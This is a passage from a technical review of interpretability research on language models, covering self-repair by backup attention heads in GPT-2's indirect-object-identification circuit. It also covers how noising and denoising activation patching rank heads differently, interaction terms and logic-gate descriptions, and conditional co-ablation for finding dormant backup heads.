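The slopes agree well with earlier results. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has by far the steepest slope. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 come next, and they are the two backup heads whose ablation effects grew most in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests. Head 11.6 is one of the two likely backups that Gong and colleagues found outside the published circuit.

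Head 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because it reacts to the name movers partly through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues set the dose of 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight. Head 10.6 is harder to explain. Its slope is too small to distinguish from zero, yet its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name movers, whereas this test left 10.0 free, and they measured only direct contributions. Ahmad and colleagues' count also depends on the reference values they chose. With the values they used in the true-or-false task, all ten slopes were significant.

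### Reaction to damage or release of opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later units were already pulling against the core in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases that pull. On this account, no idle component takes over after the damage, although the name "self-repair" suggests that one does.

Copy suppression fits this account very well, and other evidence supports it. When Gong and colleagues halved the name movers' outputs, the backup heads grew by about half as much as under full removal, as a linear relationship predicts. Opposition is also common in intact models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of neurons and attention channels in 18 models and found that the total pushing against the predicted token was a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. However, Oskin attributes most of this opposition to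 the model keeping its residual stream organised, so we can't assume that ablating a component would release it.

A negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B-Instruct is a counterweight with own_r = +0.095 and γ_r = −0.093. According to the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core is neutral. It behaves like an idle backup, except that it comes into use gradually.

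Reduced suppression can also provide only limited repair. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the copy-suppression heads normally lower the right answer's lead by 0.41 logits, so they can restore at most 0.41 by no longer suppressing it. Removing ten retrieval heads already reduced the suppression by 0.32 logits. When twenty or more were removed, the other heads and MLP layers together contributed at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues measured only the combined change in these other components, so some of them may also normally lower the right answer's lead.

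The evidence favours a gradual response built into the weights over a mechanism that turns on only when the model is damaged. It doesn't show that every such response is the release of an opposing contribution. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may be uncoupled from the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Finding such a component would refute their account for that case.

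The distinction matters when a head's ablation score is low. The score is fair if later components were already cancelling the head's output, as in anti-erasure, but too low if a backup took over. A per-component threshold excludes the head in both cases.

### Why the estimates for rescaling differ

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling by the final normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in a later unit's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30% is an average share of the ablated head's direct effect, with each share capped before averaging, so the two percentages measure different things.

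In the earlier example, a 2% change in scale acted on the whole logit and offset 38% of a head's direct effect. If one later unit contributed −0.4 before the ablation and −0.1 after it, its contribution rose by 0.3. The same 2% change in scale would alter the −0.4 by only 0.008, which is less than 3% of that rise. Both percentages could therefore describe the same ablation.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm, whereas setting a unit to a dose replaces its signal with one that can be larger. The 4.5% comes from the Qwen neuron described above at a dose of −7, where the stream's norm had grown and normalisation shrank every contribution to 89% of its usual size. This rescaling raised the neuron's contribution on true statements from −2.86 to about −2.55, which accounts for 0.315 of the observed rise of 6.94. At a dose of −1, rescaling never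 accounted for more than 0.6% of the observed change.

The 4.5% is also the largest value among only three neurons, one from each of three models. Ahmad and colleagues say that it does not carry over to deletion, where they accept that rescaling occurs and needs a control. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed while ablating.

### Limits of the dose account

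Apart from the IOI test, the evidence for the dose law comes from one task and one token position, where the model answers "true" or "false". Nobody has tested it on longer answers. The response also levels off beyond a dose of −1, where many zero and mean ablations fall.

The slopes are averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so they don't predict how much repair a single prompt will show. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that uneven doses explain some of the apparent noise in self-repair, but they didn't test this on Rushing and Nanda's data. Dose may also be the wrong measure for explaining that noise. In the invented pairs above, clamping the unit to 2 changes its activation by the same amount both times, so a later neuron that responds to the activation itself would react equally in both pairs, even though one dose is 0 and the other is −3.

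Calculating the dose also requires a partner prompt for every prompt, and the same clamp would have a different dose if the partner differed in some other respect. A researcher with suitable pairs can still use the formula to check an existing ranking with little computation. Before applying a threshold to the average, they can count how many prompts pushed each head outside the range from −1 to +1.

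## Interaction effects: why two patching directions rank heads differently

When patching between paired prompts, researchers can corrupt a head in the clean run (noising) or restore it in the corrupted run (denoising). On the same 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small scores 0.294 under noising and 2.575 under denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the two directions measure different quantities and that the gap between them depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

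### The four runs

Their derivation compares four runs of the model, where Y is the logit difference at the end of each run.

| Run | Prompt the model reads | Source of the head's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y_cc |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Y_cx |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Y_xc |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y_xx |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising score the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising score the pure indirect effect (PIE):

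NIE = Y_cc − Y_cx

PIE = Y_xc − Y_xx

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the interaction:

INT = Y_cc − Y_cx − Y_xc + Y_xx

so NIE = PIE + INT. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Epidemiologists use the same contrast of four outcomes, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out for a single mediator. Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure, so it is safer to check the formula than the name.

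The interaction arises because the residual stream carries information past every head. In the noising run that information comes from the clean prompt, and in the denoising run it comes from the corrupted one. The interaction is positive if the head contributes more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and negative if it contributes less.

For head 9.9, the interaction is −2.281:

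2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

This moves the head from first place under denoising to twelfth under noising. The corrupted sentences use three new names, so little else in the model raises the "Mary" logit, and restoring 9.9 raises it a lot. In the clean run, other heads also raise the "Mary" logit, so losing 9.9 lowers it only a little. Copy suppression probably explains part of the gap too, since the corrupted sentence contains no "Mary" for head 10.7 to attend to.

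S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. Its pure effect of −0.021 ranks it 133rd, but its interaction of 1.236 makes it first under noising. The head steers the name movers away from a repeated name, so it has almost no effect in a sentence without one.

Only paired prompts allow this decomposition. Mean ablation substitutes an output that no prompt produces, so it has no matching denoising run.

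### What each score leaves out

Keeping the 26 highest scores recovers 19 of the 26 published heads under noising, as before, but only 14 under denoising.

| Group | Published heads | Kept by noising | Kept by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Name movers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 4 | 7 |
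| Negative name movers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Noising underrates heads that other heads can replace. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th under denoising, but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th under noising. Keeping the top 26 heads by noising rank would exclude only the last of these, head 9.0, but keeping the top 14 would exclude all four.

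Denoising underrates heads that need other heads to be active. It drops eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and the ninth, head 5.5, remains at rank 19 with a score of only 0.020. Under noising, head 5.5 scores 1.082 and ranks second. These heads help the model detect a repeated name, so restoring one of them in a sentence without a repeat does almost nothing.

Combining the two lists recovers 23 of the 26 heads, a recall of 0.88. The combined list would contain 35 to 42 heads, depending on how many wrong heads the two lists share, so its precision would be 0.55 to 0.66. The three missing heads (10.7, 11.2 and 11.10) have negative scores in both directions.

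Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as information about how a head works. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), whose *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* made the same case in medicine. They don't recommend removing the interaction from the noising score, since that would give the denoising ranking. In the IOI circuit, the interaction is negative for all three name movers and the four backups that resemble them. It is positive for the S-inhibition heads, the negative name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name.

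### How the counterfactual prompt changes the ranking

Suppose the output is the head's signal multiplied by a signal from the rest of the model, and both signals are 3 on the clean prompt. If both are 1 on the corrupted prompt, the noising score is 9 − 3 = 6, the denoising score is 3 − 1 = 2, and the interaction is 4. If both are 2.9 on the corrupted prompt, the scores are 0.30 and 0.29, and the interaction is 0.01. Making the prompts more similar shrinks the interaction much faster than it shrinks the scores.

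Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation (its matrix of second derivatives). The interaction is zero if the head or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output simply add. In an experiment on six IOI heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance as the patched output moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one.

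They also ranked every head in several models by both scores and correlated the two rankings.

| Task | Change in the counterfactual prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The year ending becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
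| IOI | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The year ending becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The Greater-Than prompts differ by only two digits, so similar wording doesn't guarantee a small interaction. The size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinearly the later layers respond. The correlations also give every head equal weight. Larger models have more heads, and if many of them barely affect the task, their order may be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation without changing the top of either ranking.

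Choosing more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but patching can then miss part of the circuit. With the names swapped, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that such a swap changes which name is the answer but not where that name stands. The repeated name is also in the same place in both sentences, so a head that signals its position has nearly the same output for both, and patching it has little effect. They recommend narrow changes for finding out what a particular component tracks, and changing all the names for finding every component that matters.

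The choice of counterfactual may matter less in other settings. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several ways of corrupting repeated sequences in ESM-3, a protein language model. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed, and the circuits from one corruption method were largely contained in those from the others. But an interpretability method's score on the MIB benchmark can still depend on which counterfactual is used, since MIB fixes one for each input, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

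Compiled models are a poor test of whether a method handles interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled with tracr, which was also used to build two of the models used to test ACDC. Every interaction was essentially zero in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so a patch usually affects only the operations that read that variable. Noising and denoising therefore give the same score far more often than in a trained language model.

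### Interactions within a set of heads

Single-head scores don't determine what happens when a researcher patches a whole set of heads. Write Y(A) for the output of a clean run with head A noised, Y(A, B) for a run with both heads noised, and Y(∅) for the clean run itself. The cross-interaction of the two heads is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

and the effect of noising both is NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B). In the earlier toy model, where removing either head costs nothing and removing both costs 4, the cross-interaction is 4.

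For a larger set C, the decomposition continues with triples and so on:

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE + Σ xINT(pairs) + Σ xINT(triples) + …

Each higher term is the part of a joint effect that smaller sets of heads don't account for. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, 325 of them pairwise, but one joint ablation is enough to measure their sum. For the eleven name movers and backup heads that Gong and colleagues removed, the sum is 1.30 − 0.67 = 0.63.

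If head A works only when head B is active, A has a positive interaction with the rest of the model, but the cross-interaction of A and B is negative, because noising A has less effect once B is noised. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head follow this pattern. The strongest cross-interaction, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Their separate effects add up to 2.296, but noising both would lower the logit difference by only 1.793.

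An interaction in the Greater-Than task has the opposite sign. Ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. An earlier study of this circuit described most of its early MLP layers as a chain, but a chain alone would produce negative cross-interactions.

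The combined effect of three components can differ more from the sum of their separate effects than the combined effect of two does. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features in a model of gene activity. Ablating pairs had on average 74% of the summed effect of ablating each feature alone, and ablating triples from the same biological pathway had 59%. Only eight triples were tested, and the model doesn't process language, so these percentages may not hold for language models.

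A head's total interaction doesn't identify what it interacts with, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it to find backups.

| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model (INT) | Change in noising score when the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | +0.097 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | +0.009 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | +0.260 |
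| 11.2 | +0.002 | +0.596 |

The negative interactions of the first four heads, which resemble name movers, suggest that these heads are redundant with something. Yet three of them barely respond to the loss of the name movers. Head 11.2 responds the most, but its total interaction is almost zero, so a threshold on INT would miss the clearest backup in the table.

Surprisingly, noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less than noising only the 26 circuit heads (3.68 versus 4.75). This held for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found something similar on both IOI and Greater-Than when removing edges instead of heads.

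Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the result by treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two large components. Noising the other heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

The other heads help while the circuit is intact, but ablating the circuit makes them push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too recovers 1.08. The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap in this test, so a faithfulness score includes both the separate effects of the heads outside the circuit and all the interactions among them.

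### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the simplest interactions as logic gates, in which several components send signals to one receiver. An AND gate needs all of the signals, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a one-layer toy model with two heads, A₁ and A₂. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where A₂ outputs 1.5. The scores below follow from their formulas under zero ablation, where x is the sum of the two outputs.

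| Gate | Receiver's output | Noising score of A₁ | Denoising score of A₁ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds every input of AND and ADDER gates but misses those of OR gates, where the other input keeps the receiver on. Denoising finds every input of OR and ADDER gates but misses those of AND gates, because restoring one input isn't enough to turn the receiver on. A greedy search such as ACDC still finds one input of the gate type its patching direction misses, as with the redundant edges described earlier, but a method that scores every edge separately finds neither input.

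Chen and colleagues combine the directions by extracting one circuit with noising and another with denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two circuits should have about the same number of edges, because a much larger noising circuit will contain ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND.

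Chen and colleagues search for a complete circuit by adding the noising and denoising losses and selecting edges on the total. They tested this in GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit had missed fewer important edges. It also varied less between random seeds. The two circuits were about equally faithful overall, and they accept that the advantage is mainly theoretical.

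The gates found in the IOI circuit mostly make sense. AND gates tend to join heads from different groups. For example, induction heads need input from both previous-token and duplicate-token heads. OR gates tend to join heads from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

The AND, OR and ADDER labels depend on thresholds and can hide large interactions. Chen and colleagues use their rule to sort edges. Applied to the two top-26 lists of heads, the same rule would label nine of the published heads AND, four OR and ten ADDER, and leave three unlabelled. The ADDER group would include heads 9.9 and 5.5, whose interactions are −2.281 and +1.062. Neither head is close to additive, and each gets the label only because both its scores pass the cut-off.

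Negative name movers don't fit the AND/OR scheme either, because neither gate describes harm that depends on another head. Like the induction heads, they interact positively with the rest of the model, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads are positive, whereas the induction heads' are negative. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, so the S-inhibition heads are helping 10.7 to suppress the right answer.

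### What single patches cannot determine

Suppose that patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether B would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head, A. Patching one head at a time generally can't answer this, because B recomputes its output whenever A changes. Researchers need two more runs in which they replace A's output and set B's output themselves, once to its clean value and once to the replacement. The test is

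T = Y(A and B replaced) − Y(A replaced, B held clean) − Y(B replaced) + Y(clean)

T has the same form as INT, but it measures the interaction between two chosen heads rather than between one head and everything around it. If T is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not the other head is patched.

Kadu and colleagues also calculated how much single patches can miss in an idealised case, where one number describes each head and B's output is a straight-line function of A's. A cubic formula for the logit difference then has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them, leaving 30.0% undetermined. With five heads, they can determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. In 185 runs on real activations from GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every cubic term had at least some effect on single-patch results. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction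 predicted from the connection between the two sites was more than ten times as visible when both sites were patched together as it was with single patches.

They then ran the missing tests on four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in GPT-2 small. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the changes were also small in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to numerical error.

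This is consistent with the large interactions in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results. S-inhibition heads are thought to act mainly by changing where the name mover attends, and Kadu and colleagues excluded that effect by fixing the name mover's output. They found that the two heads' outputs nearly add once both are fixed. They could not have learned this by fitting a model to the single patches. When they tried that with a cubic formula, its predictions of T had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

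Even measuring every pair may not capture every interaction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs reveals nothing about the output, so the whole effect comes from all three together. Some standard pair scores are zero in this case, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼. The proof covers the three-input case and cases like it, not every model.

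Their alternative measures how much a head improves the prediction when added to each possible combination of the other heads. Redundancy is the head's gain on its own minus its smallest gain, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. A head can therefore score high on both, whereas the two might cancel out in a single signed score. Among ten IOI heads, name mover 9.6 had a negative smallest gain, meaning that adding it to some combinations makes the answer worse. This fits its negative noising score. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all, but each additional head doubles the number.

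## Ranking heads after the main ones are removed

Testing every combination of heads in a model takes too much compute. Removing one chosen group and looking for heads whose ablation effect then grows takes less. Wang and colleagues did something similar by hand when they found the backup heads. Gong and colleagues automated the idea in a ranking method called conditional co-ablation, the most direct attempt so far to find the heads that single-head scores miss.

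### The procedure

On the IOI task the method works as follows:

1. Choose a primary set of heads to remove. Here it is the three name movers.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone in the intact model and record how the output changes.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads again and record the further change.
5. Rank the heads by how much larger the change was in step 4 than in step 2.

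The score for a head u is therefore

Growth(u) = E(change after removing the primary set) − E(change in the intact model)

where E measures the size of a change in the model's output. An ablation changes the logit of every token i in the vocabulary by some amount vᵢ, and

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Gong and colleagues then average E over the prompts.

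E measures how unevenly an ablation shifts the logits of high-probability tokens. If every logit falls by the same amount, E is zero, because a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.6 and only its logit falls, by 1, E is 0.24. The same fall for a token with a probability of 0.01 gives an E of about 0.01.

If ablating a head lowers the "Mary" logit by 0.2 in the intact model and by 1 after the name movers are removed, E rises from about 0.01 to 0.24, so the head's growth is 0.23. But squaring the changes discards their direction, so a head that switches from hurting the answer to helping it, as 11.2 did in the patching tests, can have low growth if the two effects are about the same size.

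All candidates share the same removed set, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of heads. The IOI ranking takes 283 runs over the prompts. On one GPU, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The two ablations per head capture every interaction between the head and the removed set, including interactions that involve several removed heads at once. A version that measured only pairwise interactions needed twice as many runs and ranked the backups slightly worse.

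### Why no threshold on intact-model scores can find a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to detect from its own scores in the intact model. Their proof uses a small invented model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are not, b is the backup's activation (normally 1), and w is a fixed change in the logits, such as a higher score for "Mary". The model also contains an irrelevant head with an activation of 1, which doesn't appear in the formula at all.

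| | Effect of ablating the backup | Effect of ablating the irrelevant head |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads present | None | None |
| Main heads removed | The model loses w | None |

While the main heads are present, (1 − q) is zero, so the backup has no effect on the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the backup's activation is also zero, as it is for the irrelevant head. The two heads therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Any score calculated from those three quantities is the same for both, so every threshold either keeps both or rejects both. Removing the main heads makes it possible to tell them apart.

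The proof applies only to backups that are completely dormant in the intact model, and the published ones already make a small direct contribution to the answer. The proof also doesn't cover every kind of analysis of an intact model. Ranking the heads by how much they attend to the indirect object from the last position finds the eight published backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers gives 0.93. Neither ranking requires an ablation, but a researcher would have to know what the backups attend to for the first, or which main heads to compare them with for the second.

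### Recovering the eight published backups

The main test was whether the method ranks the eight published backup heads above the other 133 candidates. It used 96 IOI sentences and zero ablation. The figures below are averages over four samples of sentences.

| Score used to rank heads | ROC-AUC | Published backups in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| AtP*, which estimates effects from gradients, in the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
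| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 | 1 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 | 4 |
| Effect after removal divided by effect before | 0.984 | 5.75 |

Removing the name movers accounts for only part of the improvement. Many heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present, and these heads crowd the top of the third ranking. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes them. The same subtraction raises AtP* from 0.665 to 0.938, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the model with and without the name movers, and very little from measuring the effects exactly.

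The ratio in the last row does better still, placing all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their standard score, partly because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero, as it is for a dormant head.

The ROC-AUC of 0.941 overstates how useful the ranking is for picking out backups, because only eight of the 141 candidates are published backups. On average, a published backup has about eight of the other 133 heads ranked above it. Average precision is 0.557, far above the 0.098 for AtP* and the roughly 0.06 expected by chance, but only four of the top eight heads are published backups. The top 20 include about six of the eight, a precision of 0.3.

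Some of those "wrong" heads may be real backups, since the published list depends on the 2% rule. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested the method on the five heads from their search without knockouts (three published backups plus 11.1 and 11.6). They had chosen these heads by attention pattern, copying behaviour and a weak direct effect in the intact model. On this list, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.983, but its average precision was still only 0.586. Single ablations had a ROC-AUC of 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

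Several controls make it unlikely that the method simply finds heads that react to any damage. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but the method also works when it ranks only the heads in those layers (ROC-AUC 0.909). For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage they caused and how far they moved the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary heads, the ROC-AUC for the published backups fell to about 0.40.

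Holding every LayerNorm divisor at its value in the intact model had the opposite effect, raising the ROC-AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore adds background growth that makes the backups harder to pick out.

The method's biggest limitation is that it doesn't help find the primary heads, so the researcher still has to supply them. An incomplete set does little harm, since removing just one name mover gives a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrong heads do more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. It's safer to start with a few heads that are certainly important than with a long list that might contain mistakes.

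### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

The selected heads could match a published list without repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues tested whether they do repair. They removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs, which kept these heads from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight published backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a lot of variation between samples.

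This shows that the response of the selected heads matters, but a large loss doesn't show that those heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP* caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a published backup.

The completion test shows whether the selected heads supply what is missing from a circuit that lacks backup heads. As in Wang and colleagues' completeness test, the researchers removed the same heads, here the name movers, from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit's incompleteness is the gap between how far the logit difference fell in the circuit and how far it fell in the full model.

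| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.499 |
| With the top eight heads by growth added | 0.236 |
| With the top eight by effect after removal added | 0.181 |
| Published circuit | 0.300 |

The heads selected by growth halve the gap and do slightly better than the published circuit. Ranking by effect after removal alone does best, although only one of its top eight heads is a published backup. A circuit can evidently come closer to the full model's response without containing the right heads.

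Gong and colleagues tried to resolve this by removing the name movers together with the eight heads each method selected, then comparing the result with removing the name movers and the published backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for the heads selected by growth, 1.71 for those selected by effect after removal and 1.24 for random heads. Gong and colleagues call the 0.99 gap a close match, which seems generous because removing the name movers and published backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total, and random heads come nearly as close. The evidence for a match is better in the model's whole output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for the heads selected by growth and 0.47 for random ones.

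### Weaker results outside the backup heads

No other behaviour has a published list of backups, so the researchers measured repair directly. They removed a primary set of heads, froze one other head at its output from the intact model and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) with three forms of prompt for each, and used separate prompts to calculate growth.

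The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 tests, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for the name movers and induction heads, 0.066 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. Many heads probably contribute almost nothing to repair, so their order would be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation. Even so, a high growth score is weak evidence that a head repairs a particular behaviour.

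Gong and colleagues also tested the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, the damage was greater when the ten heads were chosen by growth than when they were chosen at random. On average, it was 6.7 times as great.

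That average depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was 22.5. Without it, the average falls to 3.6, below the 4.4 for heads chosen by single ablation in the intact model. Outside the IOI task, there is little evidence so far that removing the main heads first reliably beats ranking by single ablation.

### Three backups that barely respond

In the patching tests, the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely changed after the name movers were ablated. If these heads are backups, their effects should have grown, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the good results on the IOI backups.

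The two results conflict less than they seem to. Averaged over all eight backups, the effect of ablating one head on the logit difference grew by 0.13 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it with patching, and by only 0.06 in the tests by Gong and colleagues. About four-fifths of the growth measured with patching came from just two heads, 10.2 and 11.2, and the growth behind the 0.06 average could be just as uneven. A high ROC-AUC also doesn't require every backup's effect to grow much, because the effects of most other heads don't grow at all and a small increase is enough to outrank them.

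The two studies also measured different things. The patching score counts only the gap between the two names, whereas E covers every token in the vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect measured by E was in the direction that separates the two names. A head's score could therefore grow a lot on one measure and barely change on the other.

Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference grew gives a third result. Gong and colleagues found an ROC-AUC of 0.971 for this ranking, which leaves about 31 of 1,064 pairs in the wrong order. Even if one backup head accounted for all of those pairs, it would still outrank about 100 of the 133 other heads. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 must therefore have gained more direct contribution than most heads did. Their total effects could still stay flat if later heads cancelled the gain, which copy suppression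 by a head like 11.10 might do.

The replacement values also differed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from a sentence with three new names, which, unlike zeros, may add evidence for another name. This probably isn't the main explanation, because conditional co-ablation found the backups at least as well with average outputs (0.974) and resampled ones (0.961) as with zeros. But the resampled outputs came from all positions in other IOI sentences, so they weren't the same as the patched values. Gong and colleagues used zeros to measure both E and the effect on the logit difference, but they report the logit-difference effect only as an average over the eight backups. Separate figures for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 would help show whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

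Whether a head counts as a backup can also depend on which heads are removed. In the patching tests, ablating only name mover 9.9 increased the effect of head 10.10 by 0.050, but ablating all three name movers didn't increase it.

### Choosing heads jointly

Greedy joint selection builds a primary set as it goes, so it doesn't need one in advance. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used it in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* to find the heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how many times a symbol appears. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measured how switching the counts shifted the model's preference between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so the experiment measures only this shift, which they call the count effect.

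They score a set of heads in two ways:

Removal = 1 − |count effect after ablating the set| / |count effect|

Recovery = 1 − |count effect − shift produced by patching the set| / |count effect|

The recovery score comes from replacing the heads' outputs with their averages on prompts with the other count, then taking the mean over both directions. A score of 1 is perfect on either measure, and overshooting lowers the score.

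The search begins with two ordinary per-head cut-offs. It keeps the 192 of the model's 384 heads whose direct effects change most with the count, then tests these one at a time and keeps the 48 with the best average of removal and recovery. It evaluates heads jointly only after these cut-offs. At each step, it tries adding each remaining candidate to the heads already chosen, evaluates the whole set, and keeps the candidate that gives the highest average.

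The stopping rule selects the first set with a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70. If no set of up to 12 heads reaches both thresholds, the procedure returns all 12 and flags the failure. The main results for the four ways of ordering the symbols were as follows.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
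| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | Yes |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | No |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | Yes |
| Random | 7 on average | 0.866 | 0.823 | Yes |

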